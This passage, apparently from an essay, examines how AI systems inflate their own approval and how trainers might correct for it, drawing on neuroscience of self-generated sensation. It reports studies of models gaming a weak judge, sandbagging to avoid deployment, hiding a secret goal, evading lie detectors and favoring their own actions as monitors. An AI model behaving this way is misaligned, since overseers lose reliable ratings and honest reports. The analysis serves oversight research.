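A useful record shows who produced what. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain what can happen when a sequence model, such as a language model, lacks that information. A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the earlier ones. In an imagined conversation, a fast-food assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that it's tacos, and the assistant agrees, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. The assistant treats its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu because that sentence is part of the text it predicts from.

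Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there. Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like the expert's, it becomes certain of winning:

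P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which they write with the word "do":

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = 1/2

The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's did not, so the model's choice is not evidence of where the prize is. The model can learn from the effects of its action, such as finding a frog, but not from the action itself.

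A second example shows how self-delusion can outweigh real evidence. One of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model given these figures starts by giving each machine a 20 percent chance of being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the chance that machine 3 is the best falls to about 8 percent. If it treats the choice as evidence, the choice alone raises that chance to 60 percent, and the loss reduces it only to 33 percent, which is still higher than before the model played. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, while the model that treated them as interventions moved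 toward the best machine in all three.

Ortega and colleagues compare the remedy to the efference copy. But an efference copy serves to subtract an action's consequences, whereas an intervention keeps them and discards only the action's value as evidence. Labeling a compliment as the system's own would therefore not remove the compliment's effect on the judge.

The label would help the system interpret what the judge says next. Suppose an assistant is unsure whether muscle turns into fat but tells a user that it does, and the user later repeats the claim. If users repeat such a claim 90 percent of the time when it is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false, the repetition should raise the assistant's confidence only from 50 to 53 percent. An assistant that ignored its own influence and treated the user as an independent source who is right 90 percent of the time would raise its confidence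 to 90 percent.

Ortega and colleagues train a model to treat its actions as interventions by letting it act and then having an expert, who knows the hidden facts, show what the right action would have been. Recordings of experts are generally not enough because they do not show what the expert would have done after the model made a different choice. The problem is smaller when the conversation contains plenty of information about the hidden facts.

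The labels also have to be correct. In the study of 25 language models described earlier, the internal mark on a model's own messages followed the role label in the transcript, regardless of who wrote the text. Labels may disappear once a model's output is on the web. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own unlabeled text will confirm its biases.

### Reading the record correctly

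Nik Khah gave three language models the button game with one verified result in the prompt. They answered correctly 93 to 100 percent of the time when the scorekeeper was false, but were much worse at recognizing an honest one. Even when nothing in the game had changed, the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrongly accused the scorekeeper 38 percent of the time. It had understood the question, because it was always right in this situation when the prompt stated the answer. Its accuracy also depended on whether the verified result came from round 5 or round 6, which has no bearing on the scorekeeper's honesty.

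The models rarely acted on a correct verdict either. In a separate question, they had to say which of two new buttons paid. In games where the two Qwen models had correctly identified a false scorekeeper, they still chose the button it reported as the winner more than 80 percent of the time.

The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and all three predate the current generation, so newer models may do better. But a checker with this weakness would make a trainer throw away honest ratings. Ordinary software can do the check when it only compares a report with a log.

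### Confessions

A log of actions doesn't show everything a trainer might want to know, such as whether a system had signs that it was taking a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to get this information from the system itself. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession, a second output produced on request after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

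A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a task and admits it, the model keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for the admission.

The judge of the confession can also make mistakes, so the method depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the second reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hard programming task. If an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance, training favors the trick. Denying the trick afterward might also fool the judge half the time. But an admission can point to the line of code that contains the trick, which is easy to check. If the judge accepts such admissions 90 percent of the time, admitting the trick earns more reward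 than denying it.

OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which the judge accepted. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. The judge could check an error once a confession had pointed to it.

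### What confessions miss

OpenAI reports that, averaged over its tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it failed to confess to about one violation in 11, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it failed to confess to almost half.

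*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* breaks down the results of the five tests for hallucination, or invented facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9 percent, so it failed to admit about 7 percent of its hallucinations. In another 11 percent of cases, it confessed to a hallucination that had not occurred. These rates are approximate because the four published outcomes add up to only 95.3 percent. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time it misbehaved.

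Most missed violations came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. That is a serious gap for detecting sycophancy. A model that has learned to agree out of habit may have nothing to report, because nothing in its processing marks the agreement as a violation.

Barak and colleagues found that after a newer round of training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say in its confession that it had broken a particular instruction. Tests of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, were an exception. In these tests, the model had a reason to do badly because a score above 50 percent would prevent its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. A trainer needs to know that motive to separate strategy from habit. Barak and colleagues also point out that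 a model may answer honestly about everything in the report and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

It is unclear how much the training improved honesty. Even without it, GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well and an error analysis found no deliberate omissions, so the training may mainly have made the reports more thorough. A more capable model might also learn which false reports the judge accepts. A report that everything is fine can be as hard to check as the answer itself.

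### Other ways to get an honest report

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested models that had a reason to lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave both the original and the trained model long tasks with a secret goal, such as getting a user to click a suspicious link, and told them to keep the goal confidential. The original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the goal's details, depending on the task.

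The secret goal was in the model's instructions, so the model could report it by repeating text it had just read. A tendency to flatter, learned over thousands of training steps, isn't written down for the model to repeat. The result also seems to depend on training the model to give wrong answers as well as to admit them, since training only on the admissions had almost no effect.

Models have much more trouble describing their own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models an abstract description of a situation and asked how they would behave. The correlation between their answers and their actual behavior was only 0.04, and they almost always denied that they would be sycophantic. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior raised the correlation to 0.22. A trainer therefore can't replace a measured forward model of approval with the system's own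 account of how it influences people. Another model's agreement with that account doesn't help much either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that such agreement is not evidence that either model tracks human judgment.

A separate monitor could look for lies directly, but tests of lie detectors are hard to interpret. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained to lie for such tests could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. When a detector fails on one of these models, the model may not have been lying.

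### Judges who miss a changed rating

If the mechanic who changed two stars to five showed the driver the altered card and asked her to explain her rating, we would expect her to object. Wu (2026) ran a similar test in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 people recruited online. Each participant read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, labelled as the selected one, and asked for a justification.

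In another instance of choice blindness, participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. The justifications for undetected swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9.0% |
| Reasons drawn from the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
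| Reasons drawn from the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

The second row suggests that many people kept some memory of their choice but didn't realize that the page contradicted it. Some participants described the swapping in a questionnaire afterward, although they had let pass most or all of the swaps made to their own choices.

The experiment shows that asking judges to confirm their ratings is a poor way to detect tampering, because some may defend a rating they never gave. The 91 percent figure is not an estimate of how many labels in real training data are wrong. Annotation companies don't normally swap answers, and their software usually keeps both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

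Wu then tested fifteen language models as judges. Each chose between two answers and explained its choice, and the next message calmly stated that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected the error, accepting it at most 1.5 percent of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 percent of the time.

The models could check their first explanation because it was still in the conversation. When Wu had them state a choice without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false attribution. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models stayed almost perfect, perhaps because they reread the original answers. A judge's record of its reasons can therefore protect its ratings, though not every model needs one.

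Such a record did little to help models resist social pressure. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error invalidated the test for two others.

### When accuracy hides a weakening signal

In a third experiment, Wu tested how altered ratings affect a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 human comparisons, reversed a random share of them, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The usual check is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer a higher score. Wu also measured the margin, which is how much higher that score is.

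The smaller model's margin fell by half when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's did when about 33 percent were. Accuracy hardly changed at first. The figures below are for the smaller model, and the last column shows how often a statistical comparison with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels detected the corruption.

| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy | Corruption detected with a clean model |
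|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose raters prefer a correct proof to a broken one 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a margin of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If someone reverses a random fifth of the labels, the correct proof wins only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the time, and the margin falls by more than half, to 1.05. The correct proof still scores higher, so the pair still counts as a success in the accuracy figure.

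A smaller margin would do little harm if every score shrank in proportion, because a trainer could compensate with more optimization pressure. But real reward models also make random errors, which reverse more pairs as the margins shrink. The smaller model changed its preference on 11 percent of test pairs when 10 percent of labels were reversed, and on 44 percent when half were reversed.

To see the effect on a system's answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. By the clean model's scores, the model trained on half-reversed labels picked no better than chance. But the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who saw only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

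Random reversals may understate the danger. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30 percent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The model judges in the earlier experiment were also most likely to accept a false attribution when their original preference was weak. Flattery probably matters most in close cases too, because a small bonus can change the winner.

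Wu kept the test labels free of reversals, so accuracy had a fair chance of revealing the problem. In an ordinary pipeline, the training and test ratings often come from the same kind of judge. If those judges overrate compliments, a reward model can learn that bias and still match the test ratings well.

A statistical test using five trained models detected the corruption at every level, including 10 percent, and a comparison with a single clean model usually detected it too. Ordinary pipelines have neither several reward models trained for this purpose nor a set of ratings known to be clean. The electric fish has less need of an outside reference because its neurons' resting rates provide an internal one.

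A clean set of ratings could be fairly small if the trainer used it only for checking. Suppose ordinary judges prefer flattering answers in 60 percent of comparisons, while informed judges who never talked to the system prefer them in 50 percent. With 400 clean comparisons, the sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap would be easy to detect. Training a reward model from scratch, by contrast, takes many thousands of comparisons. Making sure that the 400 are clean is harder than collecting them, because it requires judges who know the facts and an answer record that the system cannot edit.

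### Judges that favor their own work

Developers can get ratings cheaply by using the system, or a copy of it, as the judge. This gives the system another source of self-induced approval, because it may earn points for resembling its judge.

A judge may score its own answers highly because they are better, so a high score alone does not prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments that stand in for real quality. If a judge gives its own answers 8 points on average and the reference gives them 7, the extra point is self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses regression to separate self-preference from answer quality and each judge's general strictness, and still finds that judges favor their own answers and those of related models.

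Some of the measured bias may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that when a question is hard for a model, the model tends to answer it wrongly and also has trouble judging answers to it. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one 40 percent of the time, and a similar model's wrong answer over a right one 35 percent of the time. Then only 5 percentage points are due to self-preference.

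The bias also depends on when a model judges the action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models on tasks such as approving code changes and judging whether computer actions were safe. The models often rated an action more favorably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated and weak or absent for actions by people or other models. A developer who tests a monitor on old transcripts may therefore underestimate how lenient it will be with its own actions.

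During training, such a bias could build on itself. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) compared a system that used its current version as the judge with one that used a frozen copy of its initial version. Both began with the same flawed ratings and the same first update, so later differences came from the judge. The two systems diverged more when the initial ratings were less faithful. Freezing the judge keeps it from drifting with the system but doesn't remove any bias it started with.

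Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models against judges that had no reference answers. The models' answers became more convincing without becoming more correct, and they also misled judges from other model families. Combining several judges' scores did not prevent this. A panel of models can be useful, but its agreement is not a clean reference.

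### A predictor that could help a manipulator

An accurate model of how behavior affects a judge's ratings is also what a manipulator needs. Suppose a predictor estimates that a compliment adds 2 points to a certain judge's rating and that echoing the judge's politics adds 3. The trainer would subtract these amounts. A system optimizing for approval could use the same estimates to choose how to influence the judge, and if it could identify the predictor's errors, it could use flattery whose effect the trainer failed to subtract.

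The risk would exist even without the predictor. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a model learned which users to target from thumbs-up ratings alone. But an explicit predictor would probably be more accurate, and a system could consult it before trying anything on a real person.

Developers could respond by keeping the predictor outside the trained system. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses this kind of separation to get honest reports. Its reporter is a small set of added weights that developers switch off while the main model writes its answers, so training the reporter cannot change those answers. The system could not look up the estimates of an approval predictor built this way.

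The system could still learn about an outside predictor through its reward. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evading the detector. The model became more honest when the detector caught most lies, the training used answers collected in advance, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. An approval predictor would probably need similar conditions. The risk is smaller if trainers use the predictor only to audit finished systems, because training then can't teach the system to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

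A second reply is to reward the predictor only for accuracy, so that it gains nothing by underestimating flattery. The confession experiment with the weak judge offers some support, since reports rewarded only for honesty became more accurate. But the same model continued to trick the judge while accurately reporting that it had done so, so rewarding one output for accuracy did not stop the model from exploiting what it had learned through the other.

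A separate output may not stay honest either. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers tried to give models a section reserved for honest statements, but models trained to lie about a fact also lied about it there. Training the assistant to be more honest in general worked at least as well.

The two replies also partly conflict. Barak and colleagues argue that a confession may benefit from sharing the system's weights, because it can draw on internal information that an outside monitor would miss. The first reply gives up that access. The loss may be acceptable for predicting approval, which depends largely on the judge, but it matters more for finding out why the system acted as it did.

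Checking the predictor's accuracy also requires a reference. A predictor trained on ordinary ratings would learn to predict the whole rating. To learn only the self-induced part, it needs pairs of ratings for the same work, one from a judge the system could influence and one from a judge it could not. None of these experiments trained such a predictor, so the evidence for both replies is indirect. For now, that evidence favors an outside predictor that trainers test against clean ratings and use for audits before they let it affect any reward.

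## Where biological cancellation fails, and what each failure warns of

An audit against clean ratings can show that a predictor of self-induced approval is accurate on average, but the predictor may still be wrong in particular cases. Even after a lifetime of practice at discounting the touches and sounds they cause, people discount too much in some conditions and too little in others, and a short delay can stop the discount altogether. The experiments that revealed these errors were not about approval, so the comparisons with AI training below are analogies.

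### Discounting too much

A tap on the finger feels weaker when people deliver it themselves. The brain could predict the tap and weaken the sensation in advance, or it could reinterpret the sensation afterward, using the signals from both hands. Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006) designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*.

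Ten participants each rested their left index finger under a motor-driven lever and tapped a force sensor just above it with their right. On most trials, the motor tapped the left finger at the same moment, so it felt like tapping one finger with the other through a solid object. A second tap of varying strength followed, and participants said which tap was harder. The second tap's strength when the two felt equal shows how strong the first one felt, on a scale where 1 is the first tap's true strength.

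On one trial in six, the experimenters secretly moved the sensor out of the way. The right finger touched nothing, but the motor still tapped the left finger when contact would have happened.

| Trial | Perceived strength of the tap |
|---|---|
| Right finger hits the sensor | 0.71 |
| Right finger unexpectedly misses | 0.73 |
| Right finger hits, but the tap comes half a second later | 0.95 |

The tap felt about equally weak whether or not the right finger made contact, which supports prediction as the cause. In a second group of ten, who never touched the sensor, movement triggered the tap just as reliably, but the tap didn't feel weaker. An electric fish learns to cancel almost anything that regularly follows its command, whereas these people discounted the tap only if they expected their fingers to meet.

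*Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch* repeated the missed-contact test with 30 people. The tap again felt weaker after a miss, but the reduction was about 35 percent smaller than after a hit. So real contact seems to matter somewhat, and the original experiment may have been too small to show it.

In these tests, the participant's own movement did trigger the tap, so the discount was arguably correct. Cemeljic, Job and Kilteni (2024) report a clearer case of over-discounting in *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception*. They applied forces to the left index finger at different moments while the right hand reached toward it. The forces felt weaker and weaker as the hand approached, weakest when the hands met, and normal again after the movement ended. A force that arrives halfway through the reach feels weaker even though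 it cannot be the touch the person is about to cause. The effect disappeared when people made similar reaches without expecting to touch their own hand.

A trainer would make a similar mistake by fixing the discount before the judge has reacted. Suppose compliments usually add 2 points, so the trainer subtracts 2 from the rating of every answer that contains one. A judge who ignores compliments gives 7 points to a sound proof that contains one, and the trainer records 5. The proof has lost approval it deserved, and it now ranks below a slightly worse proof that got 6 without a compliment.

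The monkeys' balance neurons described earlier avoid some of this error because they stop cancelling when signals from the neck don't match the prediction. A trainer could add a comparable check by showing other judges the same proof without the compliment and subtracting only the difference between the two sets of ratings. This would require extra ratings, but the trainer could collect them for just a sample of answers.

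### How two honest parties escalate

Over-discounting can also build up between people. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues asked six pairs of participants to take turns pressing on each other's finger. A motor started each exchange with a force of 0.25 newtons, and the experimenters told each participant to press exactly as hard as the other just had. Neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38 percent per turn, and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns.

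A simple model explains the growth. If people feel only part of the force they produce, they have to press harder to make it feel equal to the force they received:

force on the next turn = force received / share of one's own force that one feels

A share of 72 percent would produce the observed growth, since 1/0.72 is about 1.39. This is close to the 0.71 that Bays and colleagues later measured with taps. The reduction varies with the task, though. Shergill and colleagues estimated it at about half in a separate test with 12 people, in which a motor pressed on the participant's left finger and the participant tried to reproduce the force. Participants used too much force when they pressed directly with the right hand, but were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick. Moving a joystick does not normally press on one's own finger, so the usual prediction did not apply.

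When two people escalate, each can honestly report that the other pressed harder. An assistant and a user might escalate in a similar way if each tried to match the other's enthusiasm but underestimated their own. The spiraling conversations that Sharma and colleagues found fit this description, although the study did not measure whether either side underestimated its own contribution.

*Self-Attribution Bias* gives more direct evidence that AI models go easy on themselves. Its models often rated an action more favorably when the conversation presented it as their own. The study tested one model at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when two such models judge each other. If they did escalate, asking either model who started it would not help. In the finger experiment, the force sensor settles that question because it measures both people's pushes on the same scale. A third judge could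 do the same by scoring both sides of a transcript without knowing who wrote which.

### Discounting too little

The opposite error is to treat something self-caused as if it came from outside. In 1978, Feinberg suggested that a failure of corollary discharge might explain why people with schizophrenia sometimes experience their own thoughts or actions as someone else's. Whitford and Ford's review describes more than a dozen studies which found that the reduction in the auditory cortex's response to one's own voice, described earlier, is smaller in people with schizophrenia. It is also smaller in young people at high risk of psychosis, so years of illness are unlikely to be the whole cause.

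People can hear hallucinated voices when they are not speaking aloud. For the theory to explain these voices, inner speech must also produce a corollary discharge, and some evidence suggests it does. A signal from the motor cortex precedes inner speech, and the auditory cortex then responds less to sound. *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech* (Whitford, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined this effect in people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders. According to Whitford and Ford, the effect was particularly abnormal in those who heard voices.

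Whitford and Ford conclude that such deficits "likely underpin some psychotic experiences". The difference between groups is well supported, but its cause and its link to symptoms are less certain. Giersch, Lalanne and Isope (2016), in *Implicit Timing as the Missing Link between Neurobiological and Self Disorders*, point out that the discount in schizophrenia is weaker than usual but not absent. People with the condition still correct their movements automatically when an experimenter distorts what they see, and adjust their grip normally before an object strikes what they are holding.

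The signal might also be intact but late. In one experiment that Giersch and colleagues describe, pressing a button produced a tone either immediately or after a short delay. People with schizophrenia showed as much suppression for a tone delayed by 50 milliseconds as healthy people showed for an immediate one. But a delay that short cannot easily explain why people with schizophrenia overpressed less than healthy people in the force-matching test, in which participants press for three seconds. The weaker discount made them more accurate in that test.

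Giersch and colleagues suspect a problem with planning sequences of movements. When people with schizophrenia tap a surface, they keep their finger on it unusually long, as if they needed to feel the contact before starting to lift. If they plan even a button press in two parts, their prediction of the tone might start late.

The link with particular symptoms is also unsettled. Tan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired Speaking-Induced Suppression Predicts Degraded Agency and Hallucination Severity in Schizophrenia*, report that weaker suppression goes with more severe hallucinations. But Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues (2026), in *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*, describe earlier findings on severity as mixed and note that most of those studies used broad symptom scales instead of measuring hallucinations specifically. Researchers have treated a brain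 signal that precedes a button press as a sign of the efference copy. *Corollary discharge and efference copy mechanisms in schizophrenia and controls* found no correlation between that signal and the later suppression, which casts doubt on the signal as a measure of the efference copy.

In AI oversight, the comparable mistake is to count approval that a system induced as independent confirmation of its work. Suppose ten reviewers approve software written by an AI system. Each would approve good software 80 percent of the time and bad software 40 percent of the time, so one approval doubles the odds that the software is good. If the developer starts with even odds and the reviewers judge independently, ten approvals raise the odds to 1,024 to 1.

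Now suppose all ten read only the system's own summary and reacted to it in the same way. Their approvals then provide no more evidence than one would, and the odds are 2 to 1.

| How the developer counts the ten approvals | Odds that the software is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As ten independent judgments | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| As five independent judgments | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| As one judgment | 2 to 1 | 67% |

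The middle row most closely matches the weakened discount in schizophrenia. A developer who knows the reviewers shared a source but only halves the count is still far too confident. To avoid this, the developer needs a record of both the votes and what each reviewer saw before voting.

### Effects that come late

People can tickle themselves if a machine delays the touch. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) had participants move a robot arm with their left hand while a second robot copied the movement on their right palm. The touch felt less tickly than the same touch from a robot acting on its own. Their own touch felt more tickly as the experimenters increased the delay between the movement and the touch, or changed the direction of the touch relative to the movement. The forward model therefore has to predict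 when and where a touch will come.

The timing that cancellation requires is strict but adjustable. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019) had 30 people tap a sensor with one hand and feel a tap on the other. A delay of 100 milliseconds was normally enough to make the tap feel as strong as one from outside. But after 500 taps with that delay, the delayed tap felt weaker than before, and an immediate tap felt stronger. In a follow-up, the delayed tap already felt weaker after 50 repetitions. The adjustment may have been incomplete, because the comparison with taps that involved no movement was inconclusive.

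People who learned the new delay better also tended to lose more of the discount for immediate taps. Kilteni and colleagues think a single prediction probably shifted to the later time, though they can't rule out that people learned a second one.

An AI system's influence on a judge may take weeks to show. Suppose an assistant gradually persuades reviewers that two simple tests are enough to show that a program works. Their ratings begin to rise a month later, by 1 point on average. A predictor that uses only the conversation being rated detects no flattery in it, so the trainer concludes that the programs have improved.

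The results on learned delays are somewhat encouraging, because a predictor can learn a regular delay from enough repetitions. Fifty repetitions take minutes in a laboratory, but at one a month they would take more than four years, so a trainer would have to study many judges at once. The simplest way would be to keep a randomly chosen group of judges away from the assistant, then have them and the other judges rate the same programs. If the judges who had used the assistant gave an average of 7.5 and the others gave 6.5, the extra point would be due to the assistant's influence, however long it took to appear. Some of that point might come from legitimate teaching, so the trainer would still have to find out what the judges had learned.

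Hindsight feedback does not solve this problem. Waiting for an outcome exposes a false claim about a television, but it also gives a slow change in the judge's standards more time to affect the rating. A trainer who starts correcting for slow influence should also keep correcting for immediate flattery. Otherwise, the predictor could lose the old correction while learning the new one, as the participants did.

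### Weaker, stronger or the same

Some researchers dispute that action weakens the sensations it causes. They propose that the brain instead strengthens the sensations it expects, so that people perceive them more accurately. One study reported that a touch on one hand felt stronger when the other hand moved without making contact.

*Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch* traced that result to the baseline. The earlier study had compared movement with trials on which people prepared to move and then saw a signal to stop. In a new experiment with 30 people, touch felt weaker when people stopped a planned movement than when they relaxed. Movement without contact seemed to strengthen touch compared with stopping, but had no detectable effect compared with relaxing.

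The choice of null action can mislead a trainer in the same way. Suppose a judge would give the assistant's answer 4 points and its refusal 2, but if the assistant were absent, a colleague would answer instead and get 5. The assistant's answer scores 2 points higher than refusal but 1 point lower than absence. A trainer who uses refusals as the baseline because they are easy to collect could get the sign of the effect wrong.

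Results for sound depend on loudness. Paraskevoudi and SanMiguel (2021), in *Self-generation and sound intensity interactively modulate perceptual bias, but not perceptual sensitivity*, tested 28 people with tones that they either triggered with a button or heard passively. Loud tones seemed softer when people triggered them, but tones near the limit of hearing seemed louder. Triggering a tone thus changed perceptual bias (how loud the tone seemed) but not sensitivity (how well people could detect it or distinguish its loudness from another tone's). Other studies of self-made sound have found weakening, strengthening or no effect, depending on the task.

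The study measured sensitivity to the self-made tones, so it doesn't show whether people hear outside sounds better while they act. In the electric fish, cancellation did improve detection of outside signals. A trainer should test a correction for flattery the same way, by checking whether the corrected scores separate good work from bad more reliably than the raw ones. The dependence on loudness also suggests that a trainer should not assume that effects measured with lavish praise hold for a faint hint of agreement.

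Brain recordings do not settle the dispute, because a smaller brain response does not always mean a weaker sensation. *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation* measured both in virtual reality. The brain responded less to self-made touch and to self-made sound, but only the sound seemed weaker to participants. *Investigation of sensory attenuation in the somatosensory domain using EEG* found that self-made touch reduced several brain responses, regardless of how predictable the touch was, and increased others. If prediction alone caused the reduction, a more predictable touch should have reduced the responses more.

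Some findings have other possible explanations. In *Why Self-Induced Pain Feels Less Painful than Externally Generated Pain*, Wang, Wang and Luo (2011) wrapped a ring of sharp beads in people's left hands. Participants rated the pain at 51 on average when they squeezed the hand themselves and at 59 when an experimenter did. A corollary discharge could explain the difference, but so could predictability, since people who squeeze their own hand know exactly when the pain will come and how strong it will be.

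A simpler explanation for weakened touch is that a touch on one hand masks a touch on the other. *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* cites evidence against this, since touching both hands at once does not weaken the sensation if neither hand moves voluntarily. The evidence that people discount an expected touch from their own hand is strong, but the same account is less secure for sound, pain and inner speech.

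### Coping without subtraction

An animal or robot may not need to predict and subtract its own effects if it can behave in ways that make them harmless. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* explored this with a simulated robot that had two wheels, two light sensors and a network of ten artificial neurons. The robot had to reach a light and stay near it. Half of each sensor's reading came from the light and half from the motor on the same side. The researchers added the two parts together, so a robot that predicted the motor's part could have subtracted it.

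They began with robots that had evolved without interference, then evolved them further under three kinds of interference. The fittest robots did not use prediction and subtraction. The last column of the table gives possible counterparts in oversight, which the study does not discuss.

| Interference | How the robot coped | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Appears only when a motor runs above half power | Kept its left motor below half power, which left one sensor clear | Forbid remarks about the judge, or keep one judge out of the conversation |
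| Grows with the square of motor power | Mostly kept it low, and produced its strongest bursts when the light was already bright | Let the system talk to the judge only after an objective test has settled the main question |
| Rises and falls rapidly whatever the motor does | Responded to slower changes in the light | Average ratings over a long enough period for passing moods to even out |

Avoiding interference made the robot in the first row slower to reach the light. It ran its left motor at about 38 percent of full power, whereas the original robot typically ran its left motor at about 82 percent. A robot that subtracted the interference could have kept its speed and scored higher, but no such robot evolved. Slowing down was probably a smaller change from the original robot than subtraction would have been. Rules that limit what an AI system may say to its judge would likewise be easier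 to introduce than an accurate predictor of flattery, but they could make the system less helpful.

Some robots also came to depend on the interference. When the researchers removed it from a robot in the second row, the robot approached the light successfully from only 2 of 12 starting arrangements. Cutting off all contact between a system and its judge could have a similar drawback. Their conversation may contain flattery, but the system may also need the judge's questions and corrections to do the task.

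These robots faced an easy problem. The researchers accept that if a self-caused signal and an outside signal were identical, an agent might need prediction to distinguish them. But they argue that agents outside a laboratory can often act in ways that make the signals differ.

Feedback through the environment can also change how a brain responds to its own effects. *Brain State Control by Closed-Loop Environmental Feedback* (Buckley, Tajima and colleagues, 2016) analyzed recordings from paralyzed zebrafish larvae whose swimming commands moved a visual pattern. The same fish later saw a replay of the pattern that they could not control. Slow fluctuations in brain activity were smaller on average when the fish were in control, although the visual input was identical. The statistical evidence for this difference was modest.

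An efference copy could explain the difference, but so could a feedback loop in which the fish's movements counteract its brain's own fluctuations. In a simple model of that loop,

fluctuation in control = fluctuation without feedback / (1 − wτ)

Here w is the strength of the feedback, which is negative when it opposes the brain's activity, and τ is how long that activity takes to fade. If wτ is −1, feedback halves the fluctuations. Even though the model contains no prediction, replaying the same input makes the fluctuations about 17 percent larger than they would be with no feedback, because the input no longer responds to what the brain is doing.

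A trainer could use the replay method for oversight by having a second judge rate a recording of a conversation that the first judge took part in. Both would see the same words, but only the first would have steered the conversation and received any compliments. If their ratings consistently differed, that would suggest that taking part had affected the first judge. The difference could come from better understanding as well as flattery, and the comparison would miss any persuasion that works equally well on an onlooker.

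Like the electric fish, the robots gained nothing by misreading their own effects, because their score depended on their distance from the light. If the score were raw approval, the same search would favor more influence over the judge. A trainer who wants a system to cope as the robots did must therefore impose the limits from outside, or score the system on something it cannot raise by influencing the judge.
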